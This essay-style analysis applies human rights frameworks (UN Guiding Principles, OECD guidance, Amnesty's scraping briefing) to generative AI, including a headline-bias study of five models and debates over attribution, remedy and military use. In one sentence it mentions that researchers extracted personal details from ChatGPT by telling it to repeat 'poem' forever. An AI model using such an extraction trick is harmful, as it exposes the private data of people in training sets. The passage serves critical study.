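In the last stage, the rights analysis, assessors use the metrics and their knowledge of the setting to judge the scale, scope, remediability and likelihood of the risk to each right.

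Raman and colleagues borrow the UN's vocabulary but change some of the meanings. The UN uses scope to mean the number of people affected, whereas they often focus more on which group is harmed. They also treat a harm as more remediable if somebody downstream, such as an editor, can correct the output. But correcting an error before publication prevents harm, whereas remedy in the UN's sense is what the victim gets afterwards. Principle 24 gives priority to harms that nobody can repair, so with the changed meaning, a company could move such a harm down its list merely because an editor might catch the error.

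### The test on political headlines

Raman and colleagues tried their framework on political news headlines. Newsrooms already use language models to write or suggest headlines, and many readers read only the headline of an article. The researchers chose one piece of misinformation, Donald Trump's false claim in the presidential debate of 10 September 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets.

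They collected 14 articles published in the three days starting with the debate, one each from six national, four international and three local outlets and *The Haitian Times*. They then asked five models to write headlines for the articles: Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. They also tried Grok but dropped it because its headlines were rarely coherent.

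Each prompt asked for a headline either "for" the article or one that "summarizes" it, with or without Associated Press style. It also asked for a "clear, unbiased" headline, a "factual, informative" one, or just a headline. Using every combination of these options gave 12 prompts, and 168 pairs of prompt and article for each model.

Two of the researchers labelled 120 generated headlines and the 14 originals by hand. Their labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.802, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They wrote a keyword-search program to label the rest, and it matched the human labels 78.6% of the time.

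**Access to information.** The researchers sorted the headlines by how they handled the false claim. Explicit corrections, which call the claim false, made up 53.3% of headlines. Implicit corrections, which cast doubt on it, for example by reporting that officials deny it, made up 28.2%. The remaining 18.5% left the claim uncorrected, as in "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets".

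To measure scope, the researchers also checked what share of the uncorrected headlines named the ethnic group under attack. The last column below shows the share of *all* a model's headlines that named the group and did not correct the claim, calculated by multiplying that share by the share of headlines left uncorrected.

| Model | Explicit correction | Implicit correction | No correction | Uncorrected headlines naming ethnicity | Share of all headlines |
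|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |

Raman and colleagues call Claude the strongest model here and Llama the weakest, but in their scores GPT-4o left the claim uncorrected slightly less often than Claude, and Gemini made explicit corrections slightly less often than Llama. The labelling program is wrong a fifth of the time, so gaps of one or two points are not meaningful. The gap between about 13% and about 24% is more likely to be real.

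They also warn that Claude's failures carry a wider scope of risk, because it named the ethnic group in 72.8% of them. But Claude failed fairly rarely, so it named Haitians without correcting the claim in a smaller share of its headlines than any other model except GPT-4o.

Some of the uncorrected headlines were hardly failures. One of the researchers' examples, "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy", does not repeat the claim about pets and seems a fair summary of an article about how Findlay was welcoming immigrants. Judging by their original headlines, two of the 14 articles were mainly about local residents, so headlines like this could account for a good part of the 18.5%.

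The newsrooms called the claim false outright in six of their own 14 headlines (43%) and did nothing to correct it in at least four (29%). By that rough count, the models did better on average than the journalists. The sample is small, but the comparison is useful because a newsroom deciding whether to use a model needs to know what it would print without one.

The researchers treated freedom of thought as at risk when a model changed an article's political slant. To measure slant, they used software that turns each headline into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar headlines lie close together. They worked out where a far-left headline would lie, and the point furthest from it among their sets of labels became the far right. A headline's score is its position on the line between those two points.

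This is an ingenious way to score thousands of headlines, but the headlines least like left-wing coverage are not necessarily right-wing. The scores correlated fairly well with the two annotators' ratings, at 0.759.

The models rarely changed the slant by much. They significantly amplified it in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. The researchers also measured fidelity (how close a headline is in meaning to the article), framing shift (how far the model moved the emphasis away from the original headline), diversity (how much a model's headlines varied from prompt to prompt), and tension (how unusual the journalist's headline was compared with the model's).

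| Model | Slant amplified | Slant reversed | Fidelity | Framing shift | Diversity | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.48% | 0.83% | 0.716 | 0.531 | 0.120 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00% | 0.08% | 0.737 | 0.486 | 0.134 | 0.268 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.02% | 0.00% | 0.741 | 0.535 | 0.043 | 0.297 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.54% | 0.11% | 0.735 | 0.529 | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.76% | 0.15% | 0.726 | 0.546 | 0.057 | 0.310 |

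Several of these numbers are hard to interpret. Low diversity may mean that a model pushes one view, but high diversity may mean that it is inconsistent. Mentions of ethnicity rose by 58 to 69 percentage points compared with the original headlines. Raman and colleagues worry that this encourages readers to blame Haitians, but they also accept that leaving Haitians out can hide whom the claim was aimed at.

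The two rights can also conflict. Reuters wrote that Trump "shares falsehoods" about pet-eating, and a model turned this into a headline saying that he "Makes False Claims, Spreads Viral Misinformation". The researchers give the headline as an example of amplified partisanship, but it is also a clear correction. A model that corrected the lie more forcefully could do better on access to information and worse on freedom of thought. Counterbalancing is meant for such conflicts, but the researchers score the two rights separately.

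### From scores to ratings

In the last stage, Raman and colleagues rated the risk to each right across all five models.

| | Access to information | Freedom of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Medium | High |
| Scope | High | Medium |
| Likelihood | Medium | High |
| Remediability | Limited | Limited |

They consider remediability limited because readers often see a headline on social media but never the correction, and because first impressions are hard to change.

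The ratings do not clearly follow from the scores. The models left the false claim uncorrected in 18.5% of cases, which the researchers rated a medium likelihood. The models significantly changed the slant in about 3% of cases, and this contributed to a high likelihood rating. The frequent mentions of ethnicity presumably explain the higher rating, but the researchers state no cut-off between medium and high. They also rated the scale of the risk to freedom of thought as high because access to information is important to independent thinking. Scale is supposed to measure how grave a harm is, and although this importance is a reason to value the right, it does not show that a slanted headline gravely harms anyone.

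Raman and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers one event, one task and one language, and they do not expect its metrics to transfer to medicine, law or education without a lot of adaptation. Their method of scoring slant may work less well for a single event than for a broad topic such as immigration. The original headlines are not neutral, so a model's departure from one may be an improvement. They add that companies could use such numbers for public relations, and that metrics tend to be biased towards whatever is easy to count.

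Another limit is that the researchers did not check whether an uncorrected headline led anyone to believe the claim, or whether any Haitian suffered as a result. They use "likelihood" to mean the likelihood of a bad output, which is at least one step away from a harm.

They defend the narrow focus as deliberate, arguing that a company only needs to know about its own product. That is a reasonable position for a newspaper, but it is less helpful to the developer of a foundation model, who would have to repeat the exercise for tutoring, tax advice, medical questions and thousands of other uses. The developer could at least begin with the uses where a mistake would be most severe, as Principle 24 also implies.

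### Tests of newer models

All five models are now out of date. Later researchers have measured other things, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the main test on the models' successors.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) put 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chatbots between November 2025 and February 2026. Experts judged whether each answer upheld the right in question and marked 42.1% of answers from Grok 4.1 as misaligned with the Declaration, against 35.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.2% for ChatGPT 5.1 and 10.2% for Fanar 2, a Qatari model. Another 12.5% of Fanar's responses were refusals, evasions or otherwise impossible to assess, so its figure makes it look better than it performed. The chatbots rarely rejected a right openly and more often argued around it by appealing to efficiency, security or science.

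Some of the marking is debatable. One question was whether the authorities could justifiably detain a person who had made credible public death threats but had not been violent. Grok and Gemini answered yes, which the experts marked as misaligned with Article 9. But Article 9 forbids *arbitrary* arrest and detention, and in many countries a credible death threat is itself a crime. The totals also don't reflect severity. An answer in favour of extra police patrols in high-crime areas counts the same as one in favour of medical experiments on a prisoner who consents.

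*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reason about human rights law, using realistic scenarios about the right to water. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored roughly 50–57% overall. On the closed-form questions, the models did worst at recognising that someone had breached an obligation. A developer should therefore be cautious about delegating its rights assessments to a model of that generation.

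Grading outputs is a more limited task, and models may be better at it. An automated judge built by Raad and colleagues had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 89.8% against the experts' labels. The keyword program in the Berkeley study scored 79.3% on a different task. If models can grade outputs reliably, developers could test far more uses.

Headlines may be difficult to grade, however. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a headline's framing changed how misleading and how severe four Chinese models judged it to be. Showing the models the article as well reduced the bias in their severity judgments by 54–80%, so anyone using a model to grade headlines should give it the whole article.

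## Who is responsible for a harm, and who must repair it

Testing can show how often a chatbot invents a medicine dose, but not which company must fix the error or who should pay to treat a patient who takes that dose. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the answers depend on how each company in the value chain was involved in the harm (attribution) and on its leverage over whoever is causing the harm.

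### Cause, contribute and directly linked

A company causes a harm if its own acts or failures to act are enough to produce it. It contributes if it helps, enables or encourages someone else to do the harm. It is directly linked if it has done neither, but its products, services or operations connect it to harm by a business partner. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) gives a generative AI example of each.

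| Involvement | BSR's example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A security firm designs a surveillance tool and uses it to watch political dissidents | Stop or prevent the harm and provide remedy |
| Contribute | A data supplier knowingly sells a developer data full of discriminatory content | Stop its own contribution, use leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and provide remedy |
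| Directly linked | Bad actors get round the robust safeguards of a general-purpose chatbot and use it to spread disinformation | Use leverage to address the harm |

For victims, the most important distinction is between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it. A directly linked company has no responsibility to provide remedy, as Debevoise and Enodo explain in *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017). The OECD expects it only to press its business partner to provide it.

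That line is often unclear. B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use* gives some factors for drawing it, which BSR applies to generative AI. A company may contribute to a harm by making it easier, for instance by customising a product in a way that invites misuse. It may also contribute by encouraging harmful behaviour, for instance by making privacy settings hard to understand, or by doing nothing about a harm that it knew or should have known about.

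A company's responsibility for a harm depends partly on how careful it was. Suppose fraudsters use two developers' chatbots to empty people's bank accounts. One developer had tested for fraud, blocked most attempts and closed the accounts of the fraudsters it caught, while the other ignored months of complaints. The careful developer is probably only directly linked to the harm and owes the victims no remedy, but the careless one contributed to it and owes them one. This works much like negligence in ordinary law, and it gives developers a reason to take care. But the careful developer's victims have lost just as much money and can recover it only from the fraudsters. Developers are also the first to judge their own conduct, and they save money by concluding that they were careful.

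In one of the OECD's examples, a company designs a system that analyses workers' emails and camera footage and flags those who seem hostile to their employer. It sells the system to a warehouse operator with a record of illegal union-busting, which uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to hurt people, the design lacked safeguards and the customer had a bad record. In a variant, an academic institution gets the same system for a productivity study, then secretly monitors its own staff. The OECD concludes that the seller did not substantially facilitate this harm, since the stated purpose was harmless and the customer was not an obvious risk.

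That reasoning is lenient towards the seller. The safeguards were missing in both cases, and an employer can be expected to use a staff-monitoring system to monitor staff. The same reasoning favors the developer of a foundation model even more, because the model has no single intended use that is likely to hurt people. Such a developer is most likely to contribute to harm by leaving out safeguards and failing to check its customers.

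Attribution can also change over time. In another OECD example, a company buys labelled images for a skin cancer detector from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from the work and get no support. The buyer is at first only directly linked to this harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to it.

Neither the UN nor the OECD has a formula for dividing the cost when several companies contribute to a harm. Four companies contributed in BSR's example of the wrong tax filing dates. If 100,000 taxpayers each pay a $20 late fee, the total loss is $2 million, and each company can argue for a smaller share of it. If the companies split the cost equally, each taxpayer could claim only $5 from each company, and is unlikely to pursue four companies for that amount.

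### Leverage over hosted and open models

A debt collector might use a language model to write thousands of letters that appear to come from a court, frightening people into paying debts they do not owe. The developer's options for responding depend on how it released the model.

A developer that sells access through an interface runs the model on servers it controls. The developer can check who its customers are, limit how much they generate, filter out requests for fake court documents and look for accounts that make such requests in bulk. When it finds the debt collector, it can close the account. The OECD recommends several of these measures. It also suggests that a company can withhold services that a product needs after it is sold, such as updates, customer support and servers. If the product is a hosted model, a customer who loses the servers also loses access to the model.

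The developer may instead have published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. The debt collector then runs the model on its own machines, so the developer sees none of the requests and has no account to close. The developer can threaten to sue for breach of the licence, but it would have to find out who the debt collector is, and the OECD warns that such licences may be difficult to enforce for downloadable models. It can also withhold the next version, but the debt collector can keep using the one it has.

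A developer has nearly all of its leverage over an open model before release. BSR advises developers to consider at that point what leverage they have to reduce and remedy harm from later uses, and how restricting access could harm people's rights. For example, a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside server may need a model it can run itself.

A developer with little leverage can still have a lot of responsibility. If it published a model without reasonable precautions against a misuse it should have foreseen, it contributed to the harm and owes remedy, even if it can no longer stop the misuse. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that lacks leverage should also try to get more. An open-weights developer could ask websites that host modified copies of its model to remove any sold for fraud.

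Direct linkage is harder to apply to open models. Principle 13 covers harms that are linked to a company "by their business relationships", and it is debatable whether a stranger who downloads a free model has such a relationship with the developer. If there is no such relationship, the developer either contributed to the debt collector's fraud or has no responsibility for it.

The developer of a hosted model may sell through resellers and never deal with the final customer, so the OECD suggests putting due diligence requirements in resellers' contracts and giving resellers a way to report risks. To catch misuse, the developer also has to monitor what its customers do, which threatens their privacy. BSR recommends counterbalancing customers' right to privacy with the right to be protected from misuse. Monitoring also reveals more harms, so the developer bears more responsibility if it does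 nothing. But it is also responsible for harms it should have known about, so this is not a reason to stop monitoring.

### What the OECD expects of a foundation model developer

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD divides companies into three groups. The first is suppliers, which provide data, code, computing power or money, and so include investors. The second group designs, develops, deploys and operates AI systems, and includes foundation model developers. The third is users, which use AI in their own business, such as banks and manufacturers. The EU's AI Act calls roughly this third group "deployers", so a bank that uses a bought-in chatbot is a user in the OECD's terms but a deployer under the Act.

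The OECD's six steps apply to every group. For a foundation model developer, they include the following:

1. **Adopt a policy.** Make the board and senior managers responsible for it, and build it into staff incentives.
2. **Identify harms.** Keep a register of AI systems, consult the people at risk and look for foreseeable misuse. This includes misuse by the developer's own staff before release. Flag high-risk sales for closer checks.
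3. **Stop, prevent or reduce them.** Release the model gradually, and plan in advance who will respond if something goes wrong. If the developer is not confident that it can make the planned model safe, consider training a smaller or weaker one.
4. **Track the results.** Record incidents, and check whether business partners have really fixed their problems.
5. **Communicate.** Publish the main risks, the criteria for ranking them, the results of tests and people's attempts to get round the safeguards.
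6. **Provide remedy,** or cooperate with others who provide it.

Much of this is ordinary good management, but the third step is more demanding. The OECD says that if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, a developer should responsibly stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. It also wants a "high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of harm, but it does not define that bar or say which test results should stop a release. It describes its suggestions as examples and accepts that not all of them will suit every company, so a developer can adopt the easy ones and still claim to follow the guidance.

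The OECD describes foundation models as possible "control points", places in a value chain where a few companies deal with many others. A small firm that builds on a model cannot investigate every supplier behind it, but it can check whether the model developer does proper due diligence and gain some assurance if so. This is efficient, but a developer's careless assessment can mislead thousands of firms at once. Those firms may have little leverage over the developer. The OECD acknowledges that there are so few developers of general-purpose AI that a customer may find it difficult or impossible to leave one.

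### The critics

OECD Watch complained that the guidance does not identify AI's many harms. According to Petterson, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD also objected that the guidance contained no concrete recommendations on specific risks such as violations of labour rights.

The OECD deliberately left out a list of harms. It calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says this will keep the guidance from going out of date. The guidance does include some examples, such as a chatbot that recommends self-harm and a biased welfare system that cancels thousands of families' benefits. The OECD also planned to launch an online tool in mid-2026 to help companies understand AI risks, which it can update more easily than a publication. Still, the criticism is a good one, because without a list a small company has to work out for itself where to look. A list can carry a date and a warning that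 it is incomplete, and B-Tech had already published one in 2023.

OECD Watch also objects that the OECD does not "call out" governments as users of AI, and as potential misusers in repressive states. This is mostly fair. The customers in the OECD's examples of attribution are a warehouse operator and an academic institution, and an example with a police force or an army would have been more useful. But the OECD does name policing, criminal justice and border control among the high-risk uses, and it tells companies to avoid the use of AI to repress peaceful protest. It could also reply that it wrote the guidance for companies, and that governments have their own duties.

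The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) covers governments and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. The group found that existing routes to remedy were struggling to keep up with the spread of AI. It mostly considered "narrow" systems built for particular tasks, however, so its report is less useful for foundation models. The UN human rights office presented another report at the same session of the Human Rights Council, on how states and the companies that design, develop and implement AI can apply the UN Guiding Principles, according to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. In 2026 the office published a further report on states' own due diligence, with particular attention to high-risk public and military uses, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks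 across AI lifecycle*.

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that works across Southeast Asia, objects to the whole approach. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco rejects the idea that a human rights violation can be a "risk", arguing that this language turns violations into probabilities that a company can manage, or even accept for the sake of progress.

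A company has to think about harms before they happen, and a harm that has not happened yet is a risk. The United Nations uses the word this way. The commentary to Principle 17 uses "human rights risks" to mean potential harms, which a company should prevent or reduce, while actual harms call for remedy. The OECD is less careful, and at several points writes "actual and potential adverse impacts (i.e., risks)". A woman whose employer has already dismissed her for joining a union is not at risk of dismissal, so Linis-Dinco is right about the wording.

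The point about accepting harm also has some merit. The OECD advises companies to set "risk-tolerance thresholds", while BSR holds that tolerating risks to human rights is not acceptable. They may disagree less than their wording suggests, because the OECD wants companies to use the thresholds to sort risks and decide which need closer study, and BSR concedes that no company can remove every risk. But a company could use the OECD's phrase to justify ignoring a harm.

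Some of Linis-Dinco's other criticisms are weaker. One is that the OECD never mentions data labellers, but its skin cancer example is about them. Another is that the OECD excludes the mining and manufacturing behind AI hardware, which is true, but it has separate guidance on minerals and electronics. Linis-Dinco also objects that the OECD only asks companies to "consider" staying out of countries where they cannot respect human rights. Voluntary guidance cannot compel them to do more, which is why Manushya wants binding laws.

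### What remedy would involve

Besides restitution, compensation, apologies and guarantees against repetition, the OECD's list of remedies includes rehabilitation, such as medical and psychological care.

Suppose a chatbot has told a stalker where Jane Doe lives. Restitution is impossible once the stalker knows the address. The companies involved could pay for her to move house and for counselling, and they could apologise. To prevent this from happening again, the product builder could filter out her address the same day, but the address would still be in the model. The developer could remove it from the training data for the next model, although people who had downloaded the old model's weights would still have them.

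Before any of that, she has to find someone to complain to. She may know the name of the chatbot, but probably not which company trained the model or who supplied the data. BSR, which devotes one of its eight practitioner guides to remedy, has proposed a single point of contact, which would spare her from investigating the value chain herself. But this would achieve little if the contact only forwarded her complaint to four companies that blamed each other. It would work better if the companies had agreed in advance to share their records and to have one of them pay her first, then settle how to divide the cost afterwards.

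Under Principle 31, a complaint channel should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of learning. Companies should also consult the people it is for. B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* recommends these criteria to technology companies. For a model developer, accessibility means accepting complaints from people without an account, in the languages the model can produce. For example, someone defamed in the model's Tamil output should be able to complain in Tamil.

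Jane Doe may have only a screenshot as evidence, or no evidence at all, because the chatbot gave her address to somebody else. The developer or product builder may have a record of the conversation, but it may delete such records after a short time to protect its users' privacy, so it needs to preserve the relevant ones as soon as a complaint arrives. The staff who handle complaints also need enough authority to get the product changed.

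Oxfam found that many companies' complaint channels are poorly designed and disconnected from the people they should serve. It recommends several layers of channels, with a clear way to take a complaint from one to the next. A company's own channel can settle a dispute early, but according to the commentary in Shift's *Access to Remedy*, effective courts remain central to obtaining a remedy.

The OECD's National Contact Points offer a step between the company and the courts. Governments set up these offices to promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and handle complaints under them. According to the OECD, any person or organisation can bring a case where the company is based or operates, about its conduct anywhere in the world. The office then offers mediation or a similar procedure, and at the end it must publish a statement, which may include recommendations. It cannot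 order a company to pay compensation. A complainant could use this process against a foundation model developer, and the new guidance gives the offices a more precise standard for judging one. The guidance mentions no such case, but this is weak evidence that nobody has brought one, because the OECD keeps its record of cases in a separate public database.

### Military use of commercial models in 2026

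The attribution test is hardest to apply to a customer that keeps its work secret. One example is the US Department of Defense, which has dealt with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Linis-Dinco links to a press report that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, and to a CBS News report on Claude and the war with Iran. In such reports, "used" could mean that Claude helped choose targets or that it summarised emails, so they do not establish that it contributed to any harm.

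More is public about Anthropic's dispute with the department. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*, Anthropic said it had asked for limits on the use of its AI, including no mass domestic surveillance and no development of autonomous lethal weapons. The negotiations failed, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which severely limited its ability to work with military contractors. On 9 March 2026 Anthropic sued the department and other federal agencies and sought a temporary restraining order. Hours later, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that without public law, the limits developers put in their contracts and technology are "a vital safeguard" against catastrophic misuse.

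Amnesty International's *Global: Response from Open AI to Amnesty International* records that the organisation wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May 2026 about the human rights risks of military use. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published that document. OpenAI (2026) replied on 12 May that its agreement with the department contains three "red lines", which bar the department from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems or for high-stakes automated decisions. The agreement also prohibits illegal uses. OpenAI added that, beyond the contract, it will build in technical guardrails and place its own staff with the department to provide oversight.

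These restrictions are real, but their scope depends on the adjectives. A ban on mass *domestic* surveillance does not protect people in other countries, who have the same right to privacy. The bans on *autonomous* weapons and *automated* decisions do not obviously cover a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves them in seconds. OpenAI's general policies require "appropriate human review" of high-stakes decisions in national security, but the letter contains no definition of "appropriate".

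Anthropic's dispute also shows the limits of leverage. Anthropic had some because the department wanted its model. But a government can punish a supplier in ways that an ordinary customer cannot, and it can turn to another supplier. The OECD suggests that companies build leverage together, as far as competition law allows. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, the department would have had fewer alternatives. The brief was a step toward such joint action, but it came from employees rather than their companies.

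Neither developer is likely to have *caused* a harm in the UN's sense, because military personnel decided what to do with the outputs. The letter and the press accounts do not include the facts needed to tell whether either developer contributed to a harm or was only directly linked to one.

| Missing fact | Suggests contributing | Suggests directly linked |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | It identified or ranked targets | It played a minor part in the operation |
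| What the contract allowed | The developer had agreed to the harmful use | The use broke the contract |
| Changes for the military | The developer loosened safeguards or tuned the model for the task | The usual safeguards stayed in place |
| What the developer knew | It had warnings and did nothing | It could not reasonably have known |
| Checks before the sale | It made none, or ignored the results | It assessed the risks and acted on them |

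Somebody also has to establish that the operation violated human rights. Killing an enemy soldier in battle can be lawful, but striking people known to be civilians is not.

If a developer knowingly supplied a model for choosing targets without adequate safeguards, and unlawful strikes followed, it would be hard to deny that the developer contributed to the harm. If an officer broke the developer's rules by using an ordinary account to choose targets, the developer would probably be only directly linked to the harm. A developer that sells to an army can foresee that people may die, so it has more to check before the sale than if it were selling to a bank. OpenAI's staff inside the department may help the company spot misuse, but their presence will also make it harder for the company to claim that it did not know.

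Remedy is the weakest part of the arrangement. OpenAI promises that if it identifies a use that breaks the rules, it "will work with the Department to remediate". That seems to mean correcting the customer's conduct, because the letter does not mention remedy for people who have been harmed. Before seeking remedy, a family whose house was bombed would have to find out that the attackers had used a model and whose model it was.

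If pressure on a customer fails, a developer can still end the relationship. Ruggie (2016) wrote that this "must be an option", particularly when the abuse is severe and there is no progress within a reasonable time. In its letter, OpenAI does not mention whether it could end the agreement or what would lead it to do so.

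## Testing training data against the right to privacy

Most of the harms described so far happen after a company releases a model, but Amnesty International argues that one happens much earlier, when the developer collects the training data. Its briefing of 28 May 2026, *Unlawful by design* (titled *Violations in the Shell* in a copy on Amnesty's Dutch website), concludes that generative AI systems built on "unlawful web scraping" are incompatible with human rights law and that governments should prohibit them. Web scraping is the automated copying of data from websites.

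If scraping only creates a risk that a model will later reveal somebody's address, the developer can try to reduce that risk. But if the scraping itself breaches people's rights, the developer is already causing harm, and under the UN Guiding Principles it should stop.

### The argument in four steps

Suppose a man wrote about his depression on an open internet forum in 2012, under his own name. Ten years later a scraper copies the post, and a developer trains a model on it. Amnesty International would conclude in four steps that this breaches his right to privacy.

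**The right to privacy can cover public information.** The man may still have a right to privacy in the post, even though he published it himself. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, and the UN committee that monitors the treaty has found that this can protect information in public areas. The UN human rights office has also written that "the public sharing of information does not render its substance unprotected".

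**An interference with privacy must pass a three-part test.** A clear and precise law must provide for it, with safeguards and judicial oversight. The interference must have a legitimate aim, such as national security or public order. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means using the least restrictive measure and doing more good than harm. A discriminatory interference automatically fails the test.

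Bulk scraping fails the privacy test because it collects personal data indiscriminately, without people's knowledge or consent. Amnesty International compares it to facial recognition systems that search huge databases of scraped photographs. It regards those systems as mass surveillance and never proportionate.

Meta and Google let users opt out of the use of their data for training, but Amnesty objects that this does not cover data that scrapers have already taken. Usage policies do not help either, since they govern what users do with the model. On this view, a developer that adds safeguards after training still has a model made from data it should not have collected.

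The first two steps are sound, but the third needs more support than Amnesty gives it. Amnesty barely discusses whether any law permits the scraping or whether the developer's aim is legitimate, and its argument on proportionality relies mainly on the comparison with facial recognition. A face database exists to identify people, whereas the developer of a language model mostly wants patterns of language, and one forum post among trillions of words may leave nothing that anyone could recover. But models memorise some of their training data. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output personal details by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

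Amnesty also relies heavily on the lack of consent. That helps to show that an interference took place, but the three-part test decides which interferences are acceptable *without* consent. A tax office does not need people's permission to look up their salaries. Amnesty does not weigh what people gain from large models either, as proportionality requires. Weighing those gains is not offsetting, because proportionality determines whether there was a breach at all. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that even bulk interception of communications by intelligence agencies can be compatible with the right to privacy, given strong enough safeguards, although it found Britain's too weak.

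### What the ban would cover

Amnesty wants to ban "standalone" systems, by which it means products that companies develop and market solely for their generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. A word processor with an optional AI feature is not standalone.

This distinction is odd, because the same model, trained on the same scraped pages, can run both a chatbot and a writing assistant inside a word processor. Amnesty's definition also requires the product to have its own interface for direct use, so a ban could remove a chatbot from sale while leaving other companies free to build on the model behind it. The definition makes sense for limiting the scope of a study, but much less as the basis for a law.

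In its recommendations to governments, Amnesty International defines "unlawful web scraping" as the mass collection of training data from the web "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". Its press release leaves out the condition about protection, and without that condition practically all large-scale scraping would be unlawful. Under the full definition, a developer could scrape lawfully if it protected people well enough against having their personal data collected without consent.

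Amnesty does not specify how much protection is enough. Suppose a scrape picks up the personal details of 500 million people, and the developer's filters remove the details of 99% of those people. That is a serious effort, but it leaves the details of five million people in the training data without their consent.

### The evidence and the companies' replies

Amnesty's briefing compares popular products with human rights standards, using academic papers, press investigations, civil society reports and the companies' own documentation. Amnesty did not audit any models or inspect their training data.

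Good evidence shows that developers scrape the web for training data. According to reports that Amnesty cites, up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT came from Common Crawl, a large archive of scraped web pages. Google trained LaMDA, a predecessor of Gemini, on 1.56 trillion words of public data and web text. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney rely on LAION-5B, a database with captions and links for at least 2.3 billion images. In 2023 researchers reported finding more than 1,000 images of child abuse in the database.

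Amnesty wrote to ten companies about its findings and concerns. Five had replied by the time it published the briefing.

| Company | Letter sent | Reply | Main points of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 April | 15 April | It limits the personal information used in training, and trains its models not to answer requests for private information |
| Meta | 1 April | 21 April | It is committed to the UN Guiding Principles but had no time for a detailed answer, so it sent links to its reports and policies |
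| Microsoft | 8 May | 21 May | An independent firm carried out a human rights impact assessment of its generative AI products between September 2024 and April 2025 |
| Amazon | 8 May | Date not given | It assessed the operations and supply chains of its cloud business in 2025 |
| Intel | 9 May | 22 May | It carries out due diligence but may not control every use of its products |

Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI and VMware had not replied.

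The count of five makes the response look better than it was. Amnesty asked only six of the ten about scraping: Google, OpenAI, Meta, Stability AI, Midjourney and DeepSeek. It asked the others about discrimination or the environment. Of the six, only OpenAI gave a specific answer, saying that its measures include "excluding sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data".

Amnesty responded that it had not verified OpenAI's claims and that the claims do not directly affect its findings. The first point is fair, but the second is hard to accept, because if scraping is unlawful when the developer fails to protect personal data, then whether OpenAI protects that data matters a great deal. Amnesty could have argued that excluding some sources is not enough, or asked OpenAI which ones it excludes.

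### Old models and technical slips

Much of Amnesty's evidence is old. In its press release, Amnesty names GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as one of the models it researched. Amnesty acknowledges that what GPT-5 was trained on is unknown, but considers it "highly likely" that newer models build on the same kind of scraped data. The inference is reasonable, especially since the privacy policies of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which Amnesty consulted in February 2026, describe collecting public web content for training.

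Current models almost certainly depend on scraping, but this does not prove that the scraping was unlawful in Amnesty's sense. Evidence about GPT-3 cannot show how a developer filtered the data for a model it trained years later. Amnesty therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a company neither discloses its sources nor has a process for excluding personal data, Amnesty holds that its scraping "should be considered unlawful". That fits the UN Guiding Principles, which expect companies to "know and show" that they respect rights. But a secretive developer may still have filtered its data carefully, so secrecy is a better reason to demand disclosure than to ban the product.

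The briefing also contains technical mistakes. One section describes OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them. On the next page, Amnesty lists it among the tools that use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images. The diffusion description is right for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Elsewhere Amnesty describes a model's parameters as "predictive models", when they are the numbers that training adjusts. These mistakes do not affect the argument about privacy, because the people in the scraped pictures have the same complaint whichever design the developer chose.

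### Applying a state's test to a company

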